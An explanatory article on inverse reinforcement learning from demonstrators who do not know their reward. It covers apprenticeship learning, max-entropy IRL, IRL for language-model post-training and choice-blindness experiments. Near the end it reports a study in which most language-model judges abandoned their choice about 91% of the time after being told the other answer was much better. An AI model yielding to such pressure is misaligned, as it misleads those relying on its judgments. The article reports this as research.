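# Learning a Reward from Non-Expert Demonstrators Who Do Not Know It

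## Rewards, demonstrations and demonstrators who do not know the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from how they behave. Its output is a reward function, a rule that gives each state of the world, or each action in a state, a number for how good it is. Engineers turn to IRL when they cannot easily write such a rule by hand. In the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot can exploit a badly designed reward in ways nobody wanted, and that people often find it easier or safer to show a task than to program it. In IRL, a person, called the demonstrator, performs the task, and an algorithm fits a reward function to the recorded runs, called demonstrations.

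Researchers usually call the demonstrator an "expert". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) also uses the term and describes the usual assumption behind it, that the expert has a reward function and behaves optimally for it. Many people do not fit this description, because they perform badly or do not know what they want. If the demonstrator does not supply knowledge of the reward, it must come from elsewhere, typically from an assumption that the algorithm's designer builds in, and the learned reward is then no better than that assumption.

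### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning, the forward version of the problem, starts from a known reward and looks for good behaviour. Its standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, for which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

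Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a driver on a small grid of one-way streets, who has to get from junction a to junction h by one of five routes. The state is the current junction, and an action is the choice of a street out of it. Transitions are certain, since a street always leads to the same place. Every street has a cost, and the reward for taking it is minus that cost.

| Route | Street costs | Total |
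|---|---|---|
| a–d–e–f–g–h | 8 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 | 18 |
| a–d–e–h | 8 + 3 + 8 | 19 |
| a–b–c–f–g–h | 5 + 9 + 3 + 3 + 2 | 22 |
| a–b–c–d–e–f–g–h | 5 + 9 + 5 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 | 29 |
| a–b–c–d–e–h | 5 + 9 + 5 + 3 + 8 | 30 |

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) includes the reward at each step in its definition of a trajectory. A demonstration in IRL does not include rewards, so the recording shows which streets the driver took but not the reward she received for taking them.

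The discounted return adds up the rewards along a trajectory and gives later ones less weight:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards, and the best route is a–d–e–f–g–h, with a return of −18. With γ = 0.4, the first street counts much more than the later ones, so the driver does better to start on the street to b, which has a small penalty. The best route becomes a–b–c–f–g–h, with a return of −9.3, against −9.8 for the earlier route. The reward for each street is the same in both cases, so behaviour depends on more than the reward function. This is one reason why it is hard to infer the reward from behaviour.

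The optimal action value, written $Q^*(s,a)$, is the best expected return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. At junction e, with γ = 1, going straight to h has value −8, and turning towards f has value −7.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) defines the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior" and presents three algorithms. An algorithm for this task receives either the policy or a set of demonstrations, plus everything in the Markov decision process except the reward, and must return a reward function that explains the behavior.

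Suppose the driver takes a–d–e–f–g–h. The true costs explain her choice. So does a reward of zero on every street, because then every route has a return of zero and none beats another. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, in any task. Ng and Russell's own test for optimality shows this in one line. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer by Jordan Alexander, reports it, a policy that takes action $a_1$ in every state is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

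$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0.$$

Here R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix and $P_a$ holds the transition probabilities for action a. The product $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ lists the return from each state when following the policy. The condition therefore requires the demonstrated action to lead to states whose return is, on average, at least as high as for any other action. If R is zero for every state, the left side is zero and every policy satisfies the condition.

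Excluding the zero reward does not help much. Doubling every street cost leaves the same route best. A reward that assigns a cost of 1 to the street from a to b and the street from e to h, and 0 to every other street, also makes the driver's route optimal, though it has little in common with the true costs. The street from b to c, which she never used, has a true cost of 9, but with the other costs fixed, any cost of 5 or more is consistent with what she did. The feasible reward set consists of all the reward functions that fit the demonstrations under the stated assumptions, and it is infinite even in a town of eight junctions.

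Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the candidates, preferring a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. The chosen reward therefore depends on the heuristic as well as on the driver's behavior. The method also assumes that she chooses the best route. If she takes the route that costs 18 on Monday and the one that costs 19 on Tuesday, no reward function can make each clearly better than the other.

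### Noisy optimality

The common repair is to assume that people choose better actions more often and make random errors. In its usual form this assumption, noisy optimality, makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}$$

β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best action. With β = 1, the driver at junction e turns towards f about 73% of the time and goes straight to h 27% of the time. At junction a, the wrong turn gives her a total reward 4 lower than the best action, and she takes it less than 2% of the time. The formula therefore implies that people make a mistake less often the more reward it loses. It also deals with the zero reward when there are enough data, because under a zero reward the driver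 would choose evenly at every junction, which makes a long record of lopsided choices very unlikely.

Maximum-entropy IRL applies the same idea to whole trajectories. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes each trajectory by its feature counts, such as miles of interstate or number of left turns, and assumes that its total reward is a weighted sum of those counts. Many probability distributions over trajectories would reproduce the average counts in the demonstrations. The method uses the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference among trajectories beyond what the averages require. When transitions are deterministic, this distribution makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. If the drivers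 use more interstate than the current weights predict, it raises the weight on interstate, and it stops once the predicted and recorded counts agree. On the street grid, with the true costs, the model assigns about 72% of trips to the lowest-cost route, 27% to the next and 1% to the route that costs 22.

The trajectory version and the action version can assign different probabilities to the same path. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths, two of which share their first step. The trajectory version gives each path a probability of one third. The action version splits the probability equally between the two possible first steps, so the path with its own first step gets half and the other two get a quarter each.

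Their test used more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips that the algorithm had not seen, its predicted route shared 78.8% of the distance of the real one, compared with 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route. This is decent evidence that the method predicts routes, but weaker evidence that the learned reward is the drivers' own, because the study had no independent record of their reward for comparison. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, the method also guarantees that behaviour matching the demonstrators' feature counts earns as much reward as theirs, whatever their actual weights. It does not guarantee doing better than the demonstrators.

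Maximum-entropy IRL makes the strong assumption that demonstrators' errors are random. A driver who wrongly believes that a tunnel is closed will avoid it every day. Because her mistake is consistent, the method cannot treat it as noise, and the fitted reward will include a large penalty for tunnels.

### Bandits and regret

The multi-armed bandit is a simpler model of a person who does not yet know what is good. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) describes it as a slot machine with N arms. At each step the player pulls one arm and receives a random payoff from that arm's fixed but unknown distribution. The player has no junctions to navigate, so the only difficulty is learning which arm pays best while also collecting payoffs.

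Regret measures how much the learning costs. It is the total expected reward that the player loses by not pulling the best arm every time. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) writes it as

$$\text{regret} = \sum_k (\mu^* - \mu_k)\, T_k,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average payoff of arm k, $\mu^*$ is the average payoff of the best arm, and $T_k$ is the number of times the player pulled arm k. Take someone new in town who chooses between two cafés, one worth 7 out of 10 to her on average and the other worth 5. If she eats at the worse one 10 times in her first 30 lunches, her regret is 10 × 2 = 20. Some of those lunches were perfectly sensible, because she had to try both places. An observer who assumes noisy optimality would nevertheless count each of them as a sign that she likes the worse café.

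### Ignorance and lack of skill

A person may also not know a reward in a different sense from the newcomer, because she acts on it but cannot put it into words. The Gradient gives the example of driving. To write the reward down, someone would need to list every behaviour that matters and decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. Hardly any driver could do this, yet drivers brake for both. Standard IRL fits this case well because drivers' behaviour reflects the reward even though they cannot state it.

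The newcomer would enjoy one café more than the other over the years, but she has not yet had the lunches that would teach her which. Her choices reflect her current beliefs, which may be wrong. An algorithm that assumes her current choices reveal her reward will copy her mistakes. One that models how she learns might do better, because the way she switches cafés after good and bad lunches is also evidence of what she enjoys.

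A demonstrator may also have no settled reward to know. A man buying a sofa might prefer a grey one to a green one when he sees only those two, but prefer the green one when the shop adds a red one. He has no fixed preference between grey and green to hide, and more experience with sofas may not give him one. Given his choices, an IRL algorithm will still assign rewards to grey and green, but those rewards would depend as much on how the shop displayed the sofas as on him.

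Lacking skill is different from not knowing the reward. A beginner at chess knows that checkmate wins but loses her queen anyway. Telling her the reward again would not improve her play, whereas telling the newcomer which café she will end up preferring would change where she eats tomorrow. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), on robots that work alongside people, lists several causes of poor demonstrations in people who do know the goal: biases in planning, attitudes to risk, and wrong beliefs about how the world responds to their actions. It also lists exaggerating a movement in order to teach, which people sometimes do and which is hardly a failing.

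These can all look alike in a recording. A player who loses a queen may be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose. More generally, a theorem about planners (the processes, rational or not, that turn a reward into behaviour) shows that behaviour alone is not enough to separate the reward from the planner. Separating them requires something more, and assuming noisy optimality is one of several candidates.

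Learning a reward from people who do not know it raises three questions. Can we learn it from demonstrations alone, without a score, a ranking of the demonstrations, a bound on the demonstrator's error, or even a hint about whether some feature is good or bad? Can people know their own reward, or are they often closer to the newcomer or the man with the sofas than to the driver? And what can we infer from a learned reward about states that appear in no demonstration? The street from b to c is one example, since the driver's route is consistent with a cost of 5 or a thousand for that street.

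## Teaching a car to drive without writing a reward

The best-known case for learning from demonstrations without any reward information comes from driving. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently and list what they cared about: keeping a safe following distance, staying clear of the curb and pedestrians, driving at a reasonable speed, and perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane. But they did not believe they could specify how much weight each of these should get relative to the others. They granted that the true reward may be easy to name in English, for instance as "personal happiness", though a machine can't use that reward until someone writes happiness as a function of where the cars are.

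In practice, engineers adjusted the numbers in the reward by hand until the machine did what they wanted. People teach a young adult to drive by showing her, and Abbeel and Ng wanted to teach a car the same way. They proposed fitting a reward to the demonstration and letting the car plan its own driving, because highway traffic differs on every trip and replaying the driver's steering would not work.

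### Feature expectations and the guarantee

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as maximum-entropy IRL later did. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. If φ(s) lists the features of state s, the reward is $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, where the weights $w^*$ are unknown. They also required the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1. Any set of weights can be shrunk by a common factor to meet this limit without changing the best behaviour.

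The feature expectations of a policy π are its average feature counts, with later steps discounted:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected return is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. A policy that exactly matches the driver's feature expectations therefore has the same expected return as the driver whatever the weights are, as in maximum-entropy IRL.

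Near-equality is enough for a guarantee. Let $\mu_E$ be the driver's feature expectations, and suppose that a learned policy $\tilde\pi$ comes within distance ε of them. The difference between the two returns is then

$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w^*\|\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\| \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The first step follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. The second step holds because weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 form a vector of length at most 1. The bound holds for all admissible weights, so the learner does not need to find the driver's. The derivation also does not assume that the driver is good. Abbeel and Ng required only that the expert be trying to maximise the reward, "without necessarily succeeding".

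### The algorithm

The remaining task is to find a policy whose feature expectations are close to the driver's. The algorithm does this in rounds:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the driver beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise treat those weights as the reward, and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it.
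5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add the policy to the list, and return to step 2.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes this as a contest between a classifier and a learner. Step 2 builds a classifier that separates the driver from all the learner's attempts, and step 4 looks for a policy that the classifier labels as the driver. The algorithm's "reward" is therefore a way to tell the two apart, and it may have little to do with what the driver wants.

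For example, suppose a road has two lanes, which are the only features, and the driver spends 30% of her time in the left lane, overtaking, and 70% in the right. The first policy happens to stay in the left lane all the time. The weights that best separate the driver from it are about −0.71 for the left lane and +0.71 for the right. The best policy for those weights always stays in the right lane. Now no weights make the driver better than both policies, because her lane percentages lie on the line between theirs, so the algorithm stops.

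The algorithm stops with a list of policies. For any admissible weights, at least one policy on the list does as well as the driver to within ε, but which one depends on the weights, which are unknown. Abbeel and Ng suggested that the designer examine the policies and pick an acceptable one, or that the car mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each trip. On the two-lane road, a car using the mixture stays in the left lane for the whole of three trips in ten. It matches the driver's figures exactly but never overtakes anyone. This is as good as her driving if the lanes are all that matters, but the failure to overtake suggests that a feature is missing.

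Mixing the policies requires only the demonstrations and the features, but picking one also requires the designer to judge how well the candidates drive, and that judgement is information about the reward.

### Five ways to drive

The main experiment used a simulated highway on which the car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. Because its speed was fixed, speed was not a feature, although it was on the list of things a driver weighs. The car could steer into any of three lanes or onto the grass on either side. Five of the 15 features recorded which lane or strip of grass the car was in, and the other ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers then selected a policy by inspection.

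The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first, then preferred lanes further to the right, with the grass as its last choice. The "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. A third style kept to the right lane and swerved onto the grass to avoid cars, while a fourth drove on the grass and returned to the road to hit cars. The last stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars.

| Style | Driver's time in collision | Learned car's time in collision | Learned weight on collisions | Distance between driver and car |
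|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 | 0.05 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 | 0.19 |
| Right lane, nice | 0% | 0% | −0.106 | 0.05 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 | 0.04 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 | 0.01 |

The last column is calculated from the six features for which Abbeel and Ng published values. By the bound above, the nice driver and her imitator differ by at most 0.05 per time step on average under any admissible reward built on those six features. The match for the nasty driver is much looser, mainly because her imitator kept more to the right lane, while she split her time between the middle and right lanes.

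The researchers noted that the learned weights mostly look sensible, but their theory doesn't guarantee this, and the middle-lane style shows why it can't. The weights for that style are −0.51 for the right lane and −0.02 for the grass beside it, which favors the grass. The driver used neither, and preferring the grass was not part of the style she set out to demonstrate.

Each demonstration was a single run. By the paper's formula, roughly 19,000 demonstrations are enough with 15 features to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a loss of at most 0.1 per step. Far fewer were evidently enough in this experiment, but the guarantee does not cover it. In a test on a 128-by-128 grid, where the true reward was known for comparison, a few demonstrations from an optimal expert brought the learner close to the expert's return. Methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more demonstrations.

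The experiment supports the claim that a driver need not supply numerical weights. It is weaker evidence about drivers who do not know what they want, because this driver had decided beforehand to be nice or nasty and could state that aim in a sentence. She was like the motorist in the previous section who brakes for pedestrians and stop signs but cannot give them numerical weights, rather than the newcomer choosing between cafés.

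### What the designer supplied

The driver gave no reward information, but the designer supplied some by choosing 15 features from everything a camera could record about a road. The algorithm could only trade those features off against one another. Knowing which features matter also helped in the grid test, where the squares formed 64 regions and about one in ten carried any reward. When Abbeel and Ng restricted the features to the rewarded regions, without revealing the amounts, the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations.

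If the features are nearly right, the loss is limited, growing in proportion to the largest error that the weighted sum makes in any state. If an important feature is missing, the learner can match the teacher perfectly on the features it has and still do very badly. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example with five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The teacher goes to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the two best cells. The learner can detect only whether it is in the middle cell. A policy that goes to the left-hand end and moves between the two worst cells passes through the middle exactly as often, so the learner may adopt it.

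Haug and colleagues measure this danger with a quantity they call teaching risk. It is the largest change in reward that a unit change in the features can cause without the learner noticing:

$$\rho = \max_{v} \; w^* \cdot v \quad \text{over all } v \text{ of length at most 1 that the learner cannot see.}$$

With the true weights scaled to length 1, ρ runs from 0 to 1. The gap between teacher and learner is at most ρ times the distance between their true feature expectations. In the row of cells, ρ is 1 because the only cell the learner can detect has no reward. The teacher can reduce the harm by demonstrating something worse. If she moves between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, the only other deterministic policy that matches uses the left-hand neighbour, and that policy is bad but not the worst. Even if the features are right for the demonstrations, the learned weights may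 be misleading in situations unlike those demonstrated.

The designer also decided which driver to copy. The algorithm treated the nice and nasty drivers identically, and it learned to hit cars about as faithfully as it learned to avoid them. Someone who wants a safe car must already know to choose the nice driver.

### Doing better than a bad driver

Three years later, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire pointed out that the guarantee means a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations will do almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly". If a driver often crashes because she is clumsy, the car will crash equally often, even though she never wanted to crash.

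Their remedy was to assume that the designer knows, for each feature, whether more of it is good or bad. With the bad features turned round (no collision instead of collision), all the weights are zero or positive, and they can be scaled to add up to 1. The learner then plays a game against an imaginary opponent. The learner picks a policy, possibly a random mixture ψ, and the opponent picks the weights that make it look worst in comparison with the expert:

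$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\, \min_{w}\; \left[\, w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \,\right]$$

The value of this game is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the opponent fixes the weights first. The learner can then choose the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. The value is positive when some policy beats the expert on every feature. Such a policy is better under any weights the designer has allowed, so the learner can depart from the demonstration without knowing the true weights.

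The algorithm starts with equal weights on all the features. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert. At the end, it mixes the policies from all the rounds. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a similar driving simulator whose three features were speed, staying on the road and not touching other cars. One demonstrator drove fast and did not care about collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to crash and leave the road.

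| Demonstrator | Who is driving | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Abbeel and Ng's learner | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Syed and Schapire's learner | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Abbeel and Ng's learner | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Syed and Schapire's learner | Medium | 0 | 0 |
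| None | Syed and Schapire's learner | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical. The new learner drove the same way after watching a bad driver as it did without a demonstration, so the demonstration had no visible effect and the good driving came from the designer's three signs. The fast driver did influence the learner, for the worse. Since the true weights might all fall on speed, the learner could guarantee doing no worse than the fast driver only by matching her speed, and at that speed it still hit a car every two seconds.

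The sign of a weight is therefore powerful information about the reward. Syed and Schapire's analysis confirms this. A designer who does not know whether a feature is good or bad can include it twice, once as it is and once negated. To do at least as well as the expert under every weighting, the learner must then have neither less nor more of the feature than the expert. The value of the game falls to zero, and the learner goes back to copying. Later researchers used a ranking of the demonstrations, which is also reward information, to learn Atari games from poor play.

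### Several flawed flights

A learner can also improve on a clumsy demonstrator who repeats the task. In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) worked with an expert pilot who flew aerobatic manoeuvres with a remote-controlled helicopter. No flight was perfect, but the errors differed from flight to flight. They treated each flight as a noisy recording of a single hidden path that the pilot intended.

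The algorithm recovered the intended path by alternating between two estimates. It stretched and compressed the time axis of each flight to line it up with a guess at the path, then used that alignment to estimate the path that best explained all the flights and also fit an approximate model of the helicopter's physics. A separate term accounted for the slow drift in position that even experts cannot avoid. Averaging the flights moment by moment would not have worked, because the pilot flew some parts faster in some flights than in others, and the average of several real flights may be a path that no helicopter can fly.

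The loops in the inferred path were rounder and more regular than those in the demonstrations. For the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum, the researchers' hand-designed paths failed repeatedly. The inferred path worked on the first attempt, and the helicopter flew the maneuver better than the pilot had. In a follow-up, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) reported that a helicopter had performed the even harder "chaos" maneuver after the pilot had demonstrated only in-place flips.

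These results depend on the errors differing from flight to flight. If the pilot had made the same mistake every time, the algorithm would have inferred that he intended it. Coates and colleagues also told the algorithm that flips should stay in one place and that loops should lie in a vertical plane. They compared this to the advice that a novice pilot gets, and it counts as reward information in the same way as Syed and Schapire's signs. The pilot also knew what a good flip looks like and lacked only the skill to fly one perfectly. Pooling his attempts made up for that lack of skill, but it could not have made up for not knowing what he was aiming at.

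### Answers written by people

The same premise now appears in the training of language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats text generation as a decision process with no reward given. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). Helpfulness is as hard to specify as good driving, but a person can demonstrate it by writing a helpful answer. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to predict such answers token by token. This is imitation of actions, the approach Abbeel and Ng rejected for highway driving. Its known weakness is that after one mistake the model is continuing a text that no demonstrator wrote, where further mistakes are more likely.

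Fine-tuning does not output a reward, but *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proved that the fine-tuning objective is a special case of an IRL method and showed how to extract a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) tested a method that descends more directly from the 2004 algorithm. The method describes each answer by eight features that its designers chose, trains a classifier to separate the demonstrations from the model's own answers, and uses the classifier's score as the reward. The 4,000 demonstrations in the main experiment came from another language model, GPT-5.1, rather than from humans as the title suggests.

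Excluding ties, a judge model preferred the fine-tuned model to the original in 79.0% of comparisons. Further training on the learned reward raised this to 85.8%. The features were again not neutral, because they included scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another model. But when Wiliński and colleagues instead trained the fine-tuned model to maximise the plain average of those two scores, the figure fell to 73.8%, so the demonstrations did add information about how to weigh the features.

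In practice, developers seldom rely on demonstrations alone. Sun and van der Schaar explain that writing ideal answers at scale is expensive and mentally demanding, and that annotators are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing one. Developers therefore collect these choices and fit a reward to them. Each choice gives a little information about the reward, and it is useful only if the annotator can tell which answer is better.

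## Experiments in which people do not know what they want

A choice between two answers, or between two streets, is evidence about a person's reward only if it reflects a preference. Psychologists have tested how firmly people hold their preferences by letting them choose, secretly swapping the result, and seeing whether they object. They call a failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

### Defending the face they rejected

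In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs, and in three of these the experimenter had hidden a card with the opposite face behind each photograph. When the participant pointed at a face, the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid across the card hidden behind the chosen one, covering the chosen photograph with his sleeve. The participant then picked up the face they had just rejected and had to explain why they had chosen it.

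People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those who only said afterwards that they had noticed, the total was at most 26%. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others had as long as they liked. Unlimited time helped somewhat, but even with unlimited time and faces that looked quite different, people noticed no more than 27% of the swaps at the time.

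Participants' explanations for the swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations for faces they had chosen. Some cited a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others cited a feature that only their original choice had, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped photo looked solemn.

Experiments with other materials had similar results. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reported that shoppers detected no more than a third of swaps between jams or teas, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, a later experiment with 60 people, participants detected 34% of swaps when the faces were neutral and 18% when they were sad.

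In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the trick on moral opinions, which matter more to most people than jam or strangers' faces. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles and the others rated current controversies, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper that covered their opposites. When the participant folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck there, leaving the opposite statements next to her ratings. The experimenter then asked her to read out three statements, two of them reversed, and explain her answers.

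Participants immediately corrected 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed controversies, usually saying they must have misread. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. The average undetected reversal moved a rating by 4.4 points, and almost a third of reversals of the most extreme ratings went undetected. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at detecting reversals than the rest.

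An IRL algorithm would use the original choice and ignore the explanation, so invented reasons would not directly harm what it learns. The choice would be poor evidence of the person's reward if it could easily have gone the other way, but the face experiment gives some evidence against that. People given two seconds distributed their choices among the faces in the same way as people with unlimited time, as one would expect if they had real preferences and then failed to keep track of what they had chosen.

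### People who noticed and kept quiet

People may also notice a swap but be too polite or too puzzled to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews after the face experiment had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They ran the task on a computer with 64 people, swapping eight of each person's 30 choices. They measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, and at the end asked them to pick out the swapped trials from memory.

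With colour photographs, people reported 56% of the swaps at the time and later identified 83% of those they had let pass. Their pupils also widened after swaps they did not report. Many who had stayed silent said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Of the ten who never objected, eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they knew they had not chosen. Grassi and colleagues combined this experiment with a second one on faces and estimate that people had noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they did not report.

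That estimate depends mostly on the photographs, and the photograph task asked people to guess which picture had scored higher in a competition, not to say which they preferred. With black-and-white faces, the closest match to the 2005 experiment, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. They may have noticed others and forgotten them, since strangers' faces are hard to remember. So the original 13% probably understates how often people notice a swap, but with faces, people probably do miss some.

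Choice blindness also weakens when people are familiar with the options. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of the swaps. In their own experiments, people reported more swaps when they were confident in their choice. This suggests that an observer should give less weight to quick choices between unfamiliar things.

### Choosing between a language model's answers

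Annotators who compare answers from a language model often make that kind of choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online workers each compare 20 pairs of answers from a public dataset of human comparisons. After some of the choices, Wu showed the workers the answer they had "selected" and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

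The workers objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One worker had chosen an answer that traced the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. Shown the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, the worker praised it as "specific and accurate". Of the 200 justifications, 21% drew on the substituted answer and 34.5% on the answer the worker had chosen, while most of the others were too vague to assign to either answer. Many workers therefore remembered something of what they had liked, even though they did not object to the swap.

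To test how unreliable choices affect a learned reward, Wu reversed some of the labels in the dataset and trained reward models on it. For a small model, the average gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers halved once 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at 33%. The usual accuracy test barely showed the damage, as the small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels wrong. Reversing 30% of the labels did far more harm when the two answers were closely matched than when one was clearly better.

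In ordinary labeling, a developer stores the annotator's first click and nobody swaps it, so the human experiment does not show that real labels are wrong at such rates. A more relevant finding is that the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of that disagreement may reflect differences in taste, but a single reward function fitted to everyone's choices cannot represent those differences.

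Language models used as judges have a different weakness. Wu tested fifteen, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Nine almost always objected when the experimenter calmly said they had picked the answer they had not chosen. But when the experimenter called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering, the typical model switched to it about 91% of the time.

### Paying to hear a poem

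Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, interfered before people made a choice, rather than afterwards as in the swapping experiments. The title refers to the boy in Mark Twain's novel who has to whitewash a fence and persuades his friends to pay for a turn. The researchers wanted to know whether people can tell if an experience is good or bad for them, let alone how good.

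Researchers told 146 students at Berkeley that their professor would give a 15-minute reading of Walt Whitman's poetry. They asked half the students whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if paid $2. They then told everyone that the reading was free. Of the students who had been asked about paying, 35% wanted to attend, compared with 8% of those who had been asked about being paid.

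A further experiment, at MIT, made it unlikely that the students had taken the first question as a hint about quality. The professor began by reading aloud for a minute, so that everyone knew what they would get. Both questions appeared on the same sheet. The last digit of each student's social security number determined which one to answer and was also the dollar amount.

| First question | Would attend for free | Average value of attending |
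|---|---|---|
| Would you pay to attend? | 49% | −$1.13 |
| Would you attend if paid? | 9% | −$4.46 |

Suppose an algorithm applies noisy optimality to the free offer, treating each half of the class as one person who chooses repeatedly. Let staying away have a reward of 0 and attending a reward of r, with β = 1. Then

$$P(\text{attend}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r}}, \qquad r = \ln\frac{P(\text{attend})}{1-P(\text{attend})}.$$

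For the first group, r is about −0.04, and for the second it is about −2.3. The algorithm would infer that the first group was indifferent to the poetry and that the second disliked it, although the only systematic difference between them was whether a digit was even or odd.

People who do not know what they want can still give consistent answers. In another experiment, students put a price on one, three and six minutes of poetry. Those who had first considered paying offered money on average, and those who had first considered being paid asked for it. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings, so each group's answers, viewed alone, look like the product of a stable reward.

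Ariely and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2003 with goods for sale. Students first said whether they would buy a bottle of wine at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Those with the highest numbers then valued an ordinary Côtes du Rhône at $27.91 on average, and those with the lowest numbers at $8.64. Yet every student valued a finer bottle more highly. An algorithm could have learned from any student's prices which wine was better, but not whether either wine was worth $20.

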